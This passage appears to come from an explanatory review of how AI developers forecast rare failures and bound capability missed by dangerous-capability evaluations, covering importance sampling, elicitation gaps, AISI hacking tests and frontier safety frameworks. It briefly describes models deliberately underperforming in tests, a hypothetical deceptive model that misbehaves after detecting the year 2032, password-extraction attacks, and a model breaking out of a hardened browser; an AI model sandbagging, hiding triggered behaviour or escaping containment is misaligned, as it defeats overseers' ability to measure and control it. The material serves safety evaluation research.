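Inputs missing from the test can only make the forecast too low. Suppose one input in 20,000 uses an unusual and very effective attack. A test of 1,000 inputs has a 95% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 is almost certain to contain several. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary inputs, and the line through them doesn't reflect the attack. A better formula can't fix this if scores on ordinary inputs carry no information about scores on the rare kind.

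### Forecasts on real user prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on 85,601 prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

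For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst deployment size, with 44 test prompts, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The error had no clear relation to model size. In the Gemma family, it was a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

Rank noise pushes the average forecast up, so it is an unlikely cause of these underestimates. The remaining explanations are that the tail rises faster than the line, or that 44 prompts are too few to include some kinds of prompt. The results do not distinguish between them. In one sample that Schwarzer and Niekum plot, the scores follow the line within the range of the test and then rise far above it, which fits either explanation. The factors are somewhat exaggerated because they come from the worst deployment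 size for each model. A test of 44 prompts is also much smaller than a developer would normally use.

Larger tests did not always reduce the error. Schwarzer and Niekum applied a similar score to a broader set of flagged prompts, with the smallest Qwen3 model and a deployment ten times as large as the test. The average forecast was 2.5 units too low with 1,000 test prompts, 0.4 units too high with 5,000 and 3.4 units too high with 25,000. They also tried four other scores, including the length of a reply and an automatic toxicity rating. With 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for three of these and too low for one. They suggest that several of the scores level off near an upper limit, which makes a straight-line forecast too high. A safety margin based on one score or test size could therefore be in the wrong direction for another.

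### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could satisfy this objective by becoming riskier, for instance by failing on so many inputs that the test always contains severe failures. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an update that would directly raise a risk score. In an early run without this restriction, the forecast error fell, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

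Their main experiment used a small Qwen3 model instructed never to reveal a password. The training inputs included rare, highly effective attacks that a test of 44 inputs would usually miss. The training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. So did a correction to the forecast that left the model unchanged. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

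The advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which a small neural network had to cross a grid with occasional traps. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training reduced it by a factor of 15. With an added correction to the forecast, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

In the first training runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models stopped giving usable replies to ordinary questions, and their output was mostly asterisks. A gentler method, designed to keep each risk score near its original value, preserved normal replies to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2.

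Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. The password score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The number that revealed the password fell from 388 before training to none afterwards. By the 3/m rule, the leak rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.04%, if the replies count as independent tests.

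The method needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training. A developer with only one deployment to assess could use those scores directly, so the method is mainly useful when many small tests will follow. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and evaluated them on new examples of the kinds of input used in training. A kind of attack missing from the training inputs could still make the forecast too low.

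### Measuring rare replies directly

The forecasts so far assume that each input's elicitation probability is known. Measuring a small probability by ordinary sampling takes many samples, since a reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing replies from a different model that produces the behaviour more often, then correcting for the difference between the two models.

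Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives reply x, and Q(x) the probability that the unsafe model gives it. For k replies drawn from the unsafe model, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the harmful replies.

Suppose the tested model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe model does so half the time. Among 1,000 replies from the unsafe model, about 500 are harmful, and their weights P(x)/Q(x) average 1/5,000. The estimate is then (500 × 1/5,000)/1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the tested model's true rate.

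The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe model can produce every harmful reply that the tested model can, but it may still be too low in most runs. Suppose half of the tested model's harmful probability comes from replies that the unsafe model gives only once in 100,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 will almost always miss them. Most estimates will then be about half the true value, while rare, very large overestimates bring the average up to the true value.

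In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues build the unsafe model by adding a fixed pattern to the tested model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They can also blend the unsafe model's token probabilities with the tested model's, or switch back to the tested model after the first few tokens. Both adjustments keep the two models similar, so a few replies with huge weights don't dominate the estimate.

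They first showed how much harmful behaviour a single reply per request can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any special attack. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. It also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe after 1,000, much as the ranking of two models by pass@k can depend on k.

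Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it did not test the method on the rarest behaviour. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^(−12), too low to check realistically with ordinary sampling.

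Small changes in wording often shifted the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Another model rewrote each request 25 times without trying to attack the tested models, and for one request to Qwen2.5-7B the probability rose from 0.02% to 45%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter, and testers still need to forecast across inputs.

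Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 30% of the rewritten requests and used those estimates to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so by the n/(n + m) formula there was a 30% chance that the riskiest request was already in the test set. The random split also put versions of almost every original request in both sets, so the test set was unlikely to lack a kind of input that appeared in deployment.

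The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an automatic judge to recognise harm. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even during a test. This objection matters more for an agent that can act on other systems than for a model that only produces text.

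Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request by extrapolating from less safe versions of it. They blend the token probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that rarely refuses, and measure each blend's compliance rate. As the blend approaches the original model, the logarithm of this rate falls roughly along a straight line, which they extend to the original. For requests the original never complied with in 100 attempts, they predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and did better than importance sampling. The test measured how well the method ranks requests by risk, so it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The straight line is also an empirical pattern, observed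 in one pair of models.

### Measuring rare inputs directly

Importance sampling can also draw unusual inputs instead of unusual replies. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most probable next token. They studied probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 in small transformers with one to four layers, where they could find the true values by brute force.

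Importance sampling methods search for inputs that make the model produce a given token, then weight those inputs by how likely they are to occur. Another group of methods extrapolates from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs. One splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so that 10,000 real activations give 100 million artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling performed best overall.

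In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) question how far that result applies to the rarest outputs. For these outputs, the search often finds no input that produces the token, so the estimate is exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which evaluators of a deployed model would not know.

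Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a probability of one in a billion is the product of nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and a few hundred samples can estimate each step. The steps move gradually through the model's activations towards those that produce the token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method was more accurate than combining activation parts in models with one and four layers, and about as accurate in a model with two. When underestimates counted much more heavily, combining parts could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. The best estimator for a safety decision may therefore be one with a known upward bias.

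Both approaches depend on choosing a realistic distribution of inputs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton (2025), gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day inputs, however large, would reveal the problem. Hilton argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases than methods that only observe its behaviour, but the experiments in the talk still used models with one to four layers.

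## Ability that the tested methods do not draw out

Running a model more times with the same set-ups cannot show what it would do with better ones. More runs close the sampling gap, which is the distance between the best observed result and the best result those set-ups can produce. The elicitation gap is the further distance to what the model could achieve with a better prompt, tool, fine-tuning run or compute budget.

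Suppose testers draw prompts at random from a large pool and measure the model's exact expected score with each one. Without a debugging tool, these scores are spread evenly from 30% to 60%. With the tool, they would be spread evenly from 45% to 75%, but the testers never try it.

| Prompts tested without the tool | Average highest score | Sampling gap | Elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.3% | 2.7 points | 15 points |
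| 100 | 59.7% | 0.3 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 59.97% | 0.03 points | 15 points |

The two supports overlap between 45% and 60%, so a score of 55% is not evidence of the higher range. A single prompt with the tool has a 50% chance of scoring above 60%, the highest score possible without it. Bias corrections for maxima don't help because they estimate that 60% limit. After 1,000 prompts without the tool, an analyst could place the limit to within 0.1 points with 95% confidence, but the estimate would still be 15 points too low for the model with the tool.

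Whether a missed ability belongs to the sampling gap or the elicitation gap depends on how the testers sample. If they switched the tool on at random in 1% of runs, the range of scores they could sample would extend to 75%, and 1,000 runs would have a 99% chance of including a score above 60%. Testers can therefore turn some of the elicitation gap into a sampling gap by varying more things at random, but they can only vary things they have thought of.

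### Training a handful of parameters

Fine-tuning can show how much ability ordinary prompting leaves unused. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway et al., 2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of a model's parameters, which usually number in the billions, and measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model this recovered. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of that improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 40% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, it would score up to 60% in the first case and 78% in the second.

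A hundred 16-bit numbers take up 200 bytes, far too little to store a new skill in full, so most of the recovered ability was almost certainly in the model already. *Bits That Count* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring information instead of parameters. A few bits in a single training example can produce a large part of a model's maximum performance if the training draws out an existing ability. Training that teaches a new ability shows a different pattern.

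The share of the improvement recovered roughly follows an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increases. The curve levels off near 100%, but 100% is defined as the improvement from full fine-tuning, so the curve can't show whether better training data would improve the model further. Donoway and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning models and in models given more compute at test time, which suggests that more test-time compute does not make this kind of elicitation redundant.

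A model might also underperform deliberately. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *The Elicitation Game* by testing elicitation methods on models they had trained to show certain abilities only when given a password.

### Larger token budgets in hacking tests

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an AI agent can use on a task, which keeps tests affordable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the ability that tests miss because of these limits. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets, which went up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's runs. When an agent's history grew too long for the model to process, software shortened it so that the agent could continue.

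Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so attackers could easily afford such budgets. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software.

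The effect is larger when expressed as a time horizon, defined here as the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. The trend in horizons for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

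The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI explained in May 2026 that without the 2.5-million limit, models succeeded so often on these tasks that it could not calculate horizons. With the limit, it could calculate them, but they understated what the models could do.

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One of its longest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. Fifty attempts with 20 million tokens each would have had the same total budget, but judging by AISI's results, none would have succeeded. An evaluator who extrapolated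 pass@k from those attempts would have predicted zero for every k.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), also from AISI, compares seven models on this network and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Better models made a much bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest models (August 2024) to 9.8 for the newest (February 2026).

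Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network so far, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an infrastructure fault. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as an evaluator should when measuring ability. Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack: according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and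 cost about $50 in compute.

Zero Energy can no longer show whether better elicitation would improve these two models' success rates, because the rates are already at 100%. If GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, its failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 22% at 95% confidence. That bound accounts only for the limited number of attempts, so the rate might be higher still with a larger budget or better tools.

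### Where more tokens helped and where they did not

Hacking suits long attempts because an agent can test an exploit and try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the gains extend to other work. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on hacking, making 12 models and seven benchmarks in total. In the earlier tests, each model made five attempts at each task. In the new ones, it made five with feedback on whether its answers were right and another five without. An agent could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was correct.

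The table compares the largest budget that published evaluations typically use with the larger budget in this study. The gains are averages over the six models and both kinds of feedback.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Had scores levelled off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | For most models |
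| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mainly for the two oldest |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | No |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | For some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | For all models |

The two large gains are imprecise. Their standard deviations across models, 10.4 and 11.0 points, are nearly as large as the averages. The FrontierMath test also had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when it did not. An attacker usually gets this feedback because an exploit visibly works or fails, but someone asking a difficult factual question does not.

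HealthBench is the clearest case in which a larger budget added almost nothing. Although the usual budget was small, multiplying it by more than 600 raised the score by only 0.3 points. Yet the best answer within an attempt scored well above the first. When McFadyen and colleagues converted the scores to passes and failures, letting the agent submit more answers raised the pass rate by 14 points. Agents often followed a good answer with a worse one, so a user who received only the last answer would miss much of this gain. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the highest-scoring of several answers is more likely to have been graded generously.

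The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because published evaluations of these benchmarks sometimes already use many millions of tokens, which left little of the benefit to measure. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased performance on software tasks by about 25%. Testing at 1 million tokens would therefore miss a substantial gain, while testing at 7.3 million would miss very little. These results concern longer attempts with one simple set-up, and McFadyen and colleagues caution that other tools or ways of dividing the compute might help more.

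They count a score as levelled off if the final doubling of the token budget adds less than about 0.3 percentage points. By this standard, scores were still rising for all ten models on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and for three of the five models on The Last Ones at 100 million. But a flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its limit. A graph of how often models *completed* The Last Ones would be flat at zero up to 30 million tokens. Counting partial progress helps because the number of completed steps rises long before any agent finishes the attack.

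Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the budget where it is lowest. That budget suits an estimate of what an attacker would pay, but testing only there can miss part of what the model can do. For example, if attempts costing $2 succeed 40% of the time and attempts costing $10 succeed 60% of the time, the cost per success is $5 for the $2 attempts and about $17 for the $10 attempts. Testing only at the $2 budget would miss a third of the successes found at $10.

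### Estimating the value of untried prompts

Testers can raise a budget step by step, but prompts have no natural order, and testers can't tell how many good ones they have missed. Spangher and colleagues tried to estimate that number from the search itself. They broke prompts into fragments, such as an instruction to avoid filler words, and collected candidate fragments from the web, a language model and the edits of GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts automatically. Then they combined the fragments that raised the score into a single prompt.

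With the small model Qwen3-8B and the same limit on model calls, the combined prompt beat GEPA's by 7.7 percentage points on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 7.1 points on HoVer, which tests claims against documents. It had no significant advantage on two of the six benchmarks. On one of these, LiveBench, no fragment passed the final check, so the method kept GEPA's prompt. Scores also varied by chance between runs of the same method. Three runs of GEPA on HotpotQA produced prompts that scored 57%, 41% and 40%, a spread about twice the gain from switching methods.

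To estimate how many useful fragments the search had not yet found, Spangher and colleagues treated each fragment as a species and used a formula from ecology:

estimated total = S + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)),

where S is the number of different fragments found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If the search has found 40 fragments, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, the estimate is

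40 + 12 × 11/(2 × 7) ≈ 49,

so about nine remain unseen. Many fragments seen only once suggest that the search is still finding new ones, while many seen twice suggest that it is running out. With only 2 fragments seen twice instead of 6, the estimate would rise to 62.

The formula works well if all fragments are equally easy to find, and otherwise it underestimates the total. Suppose there are 100 useful fragments, of which 50 are common and turn up twice each on average, and 50 are rare and turn up 0.1 times each. The search will find about 48 fragments, with about 18 seen once and 14 seen twice. The formula then estimates a total of 58, because most of the rare fragments have not turned up and so the rare group barely affects either count.

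Capture–recapture estimates the sampling gap, which is how much more the same search would find if it continued. Fragments that the search would never propose do not affect the counts, so the estimate misses them. This is why the estimate for one benchmark more than tripled when a stronger model proposed the fragments.

Even for a fixed search, the estimate is unstable. For HotpotQA, it was 337 fragments with all three sampling runs, but ranged from 159 to 498 when any one run was left out. The estimate also depends on which wordings the analyst counts as the same fragment. If paraphrases are counted as different fragments, more fragments appear only once, which can make the estimate too high.

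The next step is to estimate how much the unseen fragments would add to the score. Spangher and colleagues rank the fragments by the gain each one gives on its own, add them to the prompt in that order and record the score as the prompt grows. They then fit a curve, such as

score after k fragments = a − b/k^c,

and extend it from the number found to the estimated total. With a = 70%, b = 20 points and c = 0.5, the score is 66.8% after 40 fragments and 67.1% after 49. The nine unseen fragments would add 0.3 points, and even an unlimited supply could not raise the score above the ceiling, a, of 70%.

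The curve flattens partly because the most useful fragments come first, but the unseen fragments are not necessarily the least useful. On four of five benchmarks, fragments that the search had found only once were worth more than those it had found three or more times. On HotpotQA, the first group averaged 2.7 points and the second 0.4. If gains did not overlap, nine unseen fragments at 2.7 points each would add 24 points, but the separate gains of HotpotQA fragments typically summed to about six times their joint gain. Dividing by six leaves about 4 points, compared with 0.3 from the curve.

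Spangher and colleagues tested the curves by fitting them to the beginning of each series of scores and predicting the rest. The curve above was typically off by about 2 percentage points for predictions up to eight fragments ahead and about 3 points for those further out. Fits to only five scores were sometimes much worse, with errors of up to 43 points. Later scores exceeded the predicted score 43% of the time, which is close to the 50% expected of an unbiased forecast but far more often than a ceiling should be exceeded. The 27% failure rate of the fitted ceilings is an average across benchmarks, with rates ranging from 16% on HotpotQA to 56% on HoVer.

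The worst case was AIME, a mathematics competition, where the fitted ceiling was 48.0% although one of the prompts had already scored 63.3%. The test had 30 questions, and random changes of two or three correct answers made the scores appear to rise and then fall. The fitting program allowed b to be negative, in which case the curve falls towards a as fragments are added. This makes a the floor of the curve, but the program reported it as the ceiling.

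Spangher and colleagues corrected this by requiring that b not be negative and that the ceiling be at least as high as the best observed score. The second condition can build luck into the ceiling. The best AIME score was 19 correct answers out of 30, compared with an average of about 16 over the series, and some of that difference may be luck.

In backtests with both conditions and at least eight scores to fit, scores up to eight fragments ahead exceeded the estimated ceiling only 2.4% of the time. But the backtests covered only fragments that the search had already found. On the five benchmarks where the ceiling equals the best observed score, the method predicts no gain from unseen fragments, and the backtests could not show whether that is right.

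## How safety decisions allow for ability that tests miss

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release usually compares test results with a threshold, such as a level of hacking skill that would make serious attacks much easier. If the measurement is accurate, a result above the threshold settles the matter. A result below it leaves the developer with a second task, which is to bound the ability that the tests missed:

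highest test result + missed ability < dangerous threshold.

The missed ability includes both the sampling gap and the elicitation gap.

How strongly a low result suggests that a model is safe depends on how often the tests catch dangerous models. Suppose that 20% of comparable models are dangerous and that the tests never flag a safe one. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only half, the chance is 11%. The developer cannot tell from a pass which detection rate applies.

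### Whether tests can show that a model lacks an ability

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything it can do. Their main example comes from a set of security tests called CyberSecEval 2. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. With new supporting software from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in repeated attempts. If the danger threshold were 50%, a developer who had seen only the first result would have needed a margin of 45 percentage points to avoid wrongly placing the model below the threshold.

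They add that a model may fail a task because it lacks one component skill, then learn that skill from material it reads while in use. Tests of each component skill would not show that the model could do this.

Other researchers and developers accept much of this argument. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that models sometimes have abilities that researchers don't know about, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

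The main reply is that a developer can still argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. This is one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sets out the standard steps. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans. The developer fine-tunes the model on these tasks and shows that it still fails.

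The test shows only that the model failed the proxy tasks. The developer must also argue that the red team found every important plan, that those plans require the proxy tasks, that fine-tuning reliably draws out the relevant ability, and that the model will not gain the ability during deployment. A reviewer who is 95% sure of each of these four assumptions, and treats them as independent, can be only 81% sure that all four hold.

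*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, applies this approach to hacking. It breaks the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk into narrower claims about particular kinds of attack, then links each one to proxy tasks, test conditions and results. This lets a reviewer find the weakest assumption and ask for better evidence, though the results still give only a lower bound on the model's ability, not an upper bound.

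The two sides are fairly close on misuse. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could work in principle if testers were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, since an ability that no attacker can elicit doesn't add to the risk of misuse. Testers can have advantages, such as fine-tuning and access to versions without safety training, but they lose these advantages if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of this standard.

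Their objection is stronger for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found, or deliberately perform badly in tests. Fine-tuning can counter deliberate failure when testers have examples of good performance to train on, but they have no such examples for attack methods that humans haven't discovered.

### What the rules require

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying rules starts in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code as requiring developers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in testing, and to match both the abilities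 of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. The Code also requires a safety margin when a developer judges whether a risk is acceptable. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which must allow for possible under-elicitation, later improvements in the model's ability, and safeguards that fail.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. In 2024, the company replaced these figures with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company did so because specific methods can become outdated and the science of evaluation was not mature enough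 to justify a precise buffer.

Compute may also be the wrong unit for measuring ability that tests miss. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, six times as much compute would raise a typical MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 65%. The Naptime software raised GPT-4 Turbo's result on a different test by 66 points with no extra training. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, but a buffer designed for growth in training can be too small for a change of tools.

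When a model passes a threshold, the current version of Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low. The company recommends this for the whole industry but declines to commit to all of it unilaterally. It does commit to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

OpenAI requires its testers to approximate the most an attacker could get a model to do. They use the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, and they should also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. OpenAI decides in advance which scores on automated tests would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. If every score is lower, its safety advisory group may recommend no further action. Low scores can therefore end the assessment, even though OpenAI's framework describes them as lower bounds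 on the model's ability. The margin for missed ability is the gap between the chosen score and the level at which the model would be dangerous, and the framework gives no figure for it.

Google DeepMind's buffer mainly allows for progress between tests. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, sets an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company can lower this threshold or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small. Version 3.1, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added "tracked" capability levels. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the change but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

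| Rule | Effort required | Allowance for missed ability |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | At least state-of-the-art elicitation | A justified safety margin, with no set size |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute for elicitation | Sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Match the expected effort of attackers | Informal estimates of later gains |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | A strong argument, with no set margin |
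| OpenAI, 2025 | Best available software, highest settings, few refusals | Warning scores set in advance, with no stated margin |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Appropriate supporting software | Alert threshold below the critical level |

Of these rules, only the one that Anthropic abandoned has a numerical buffer. Buffers assume that warning signs appear before dangerous abilities do. Barnett and Thiergart doubt this, since one improvement in training or elicitation could produce both at once.

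### A threshold decision with numbers

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if an attacker could get it to solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Testers draw 100 set-ups at random from a stated pool and measure each one's expected score precisely. The highest expected score is 48%.

If scores are spread evenly between zero and the edge, the probability that all 100 scores are at or below 48% is (48/edge)^100. This falls to 5% when the edge is at 49.5%, so the sampling margin at 95% confidence is 1.5 points, and the model looks safe. The margin is much larger if top results are rare.

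| Tail exponent (γ) | Upper limit on the edge, 95% confidence | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 58.0% | 10 points |
| 4 | 82.0% | 34 points |

The developer would clear the model if γ were 1 or 2, but at γ = 4 the sampling margin alone would put the model over the threshold.

Even a correct value of γ covers only the pool that the testers sampled. To allow for other methods, the developer could look at how much its earlier models' scores rose after testing. Suppose it tracked ten models for a year after their tests, while people found better prompts and tools, and the models' best scores rose by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 22 points. These gains are measured from each model's highest score in its original test, so they cover both the sampling gap and the elicitation gap.

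If the new model resembles the earlier ones, its gain is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven. The chance that it exceeds 22 points is 1 in 11, so a margin of 22 points gives 91% confidence. That margin puts the upper limit at 70%, so the developer cannot clear the model. The chance that the model gains at least 12 points, enough to reach the threshold, is between 18% and 27%.

A developer who wanted 95% confidence from this method would need a record of at least 19 models. The record may also be a poor guide to newer models, because they can gain more from better elicitation than older ones did, as AISI found with larger token budgets. It also does not cover elicitation methods that take longer than a year to discover.

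### Two uncertain judgments in 2026

In August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability in the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

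In further tests by OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test built from 20 more recent vulnerabilities, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

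Because OpenAI treated the August result as inconclusive, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful hacking. The early caution proved correct, but one case can't show how often such warnings are false alarms.

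Anthropic's policy for AI research sets a threshold at which AI contributions double the pace of AI progress, and the company counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* that doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the threshold in the model's system card, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Counting expectations allows for some ability that no test has yet shown, although outsiders will find an expectation harder to check than a score.

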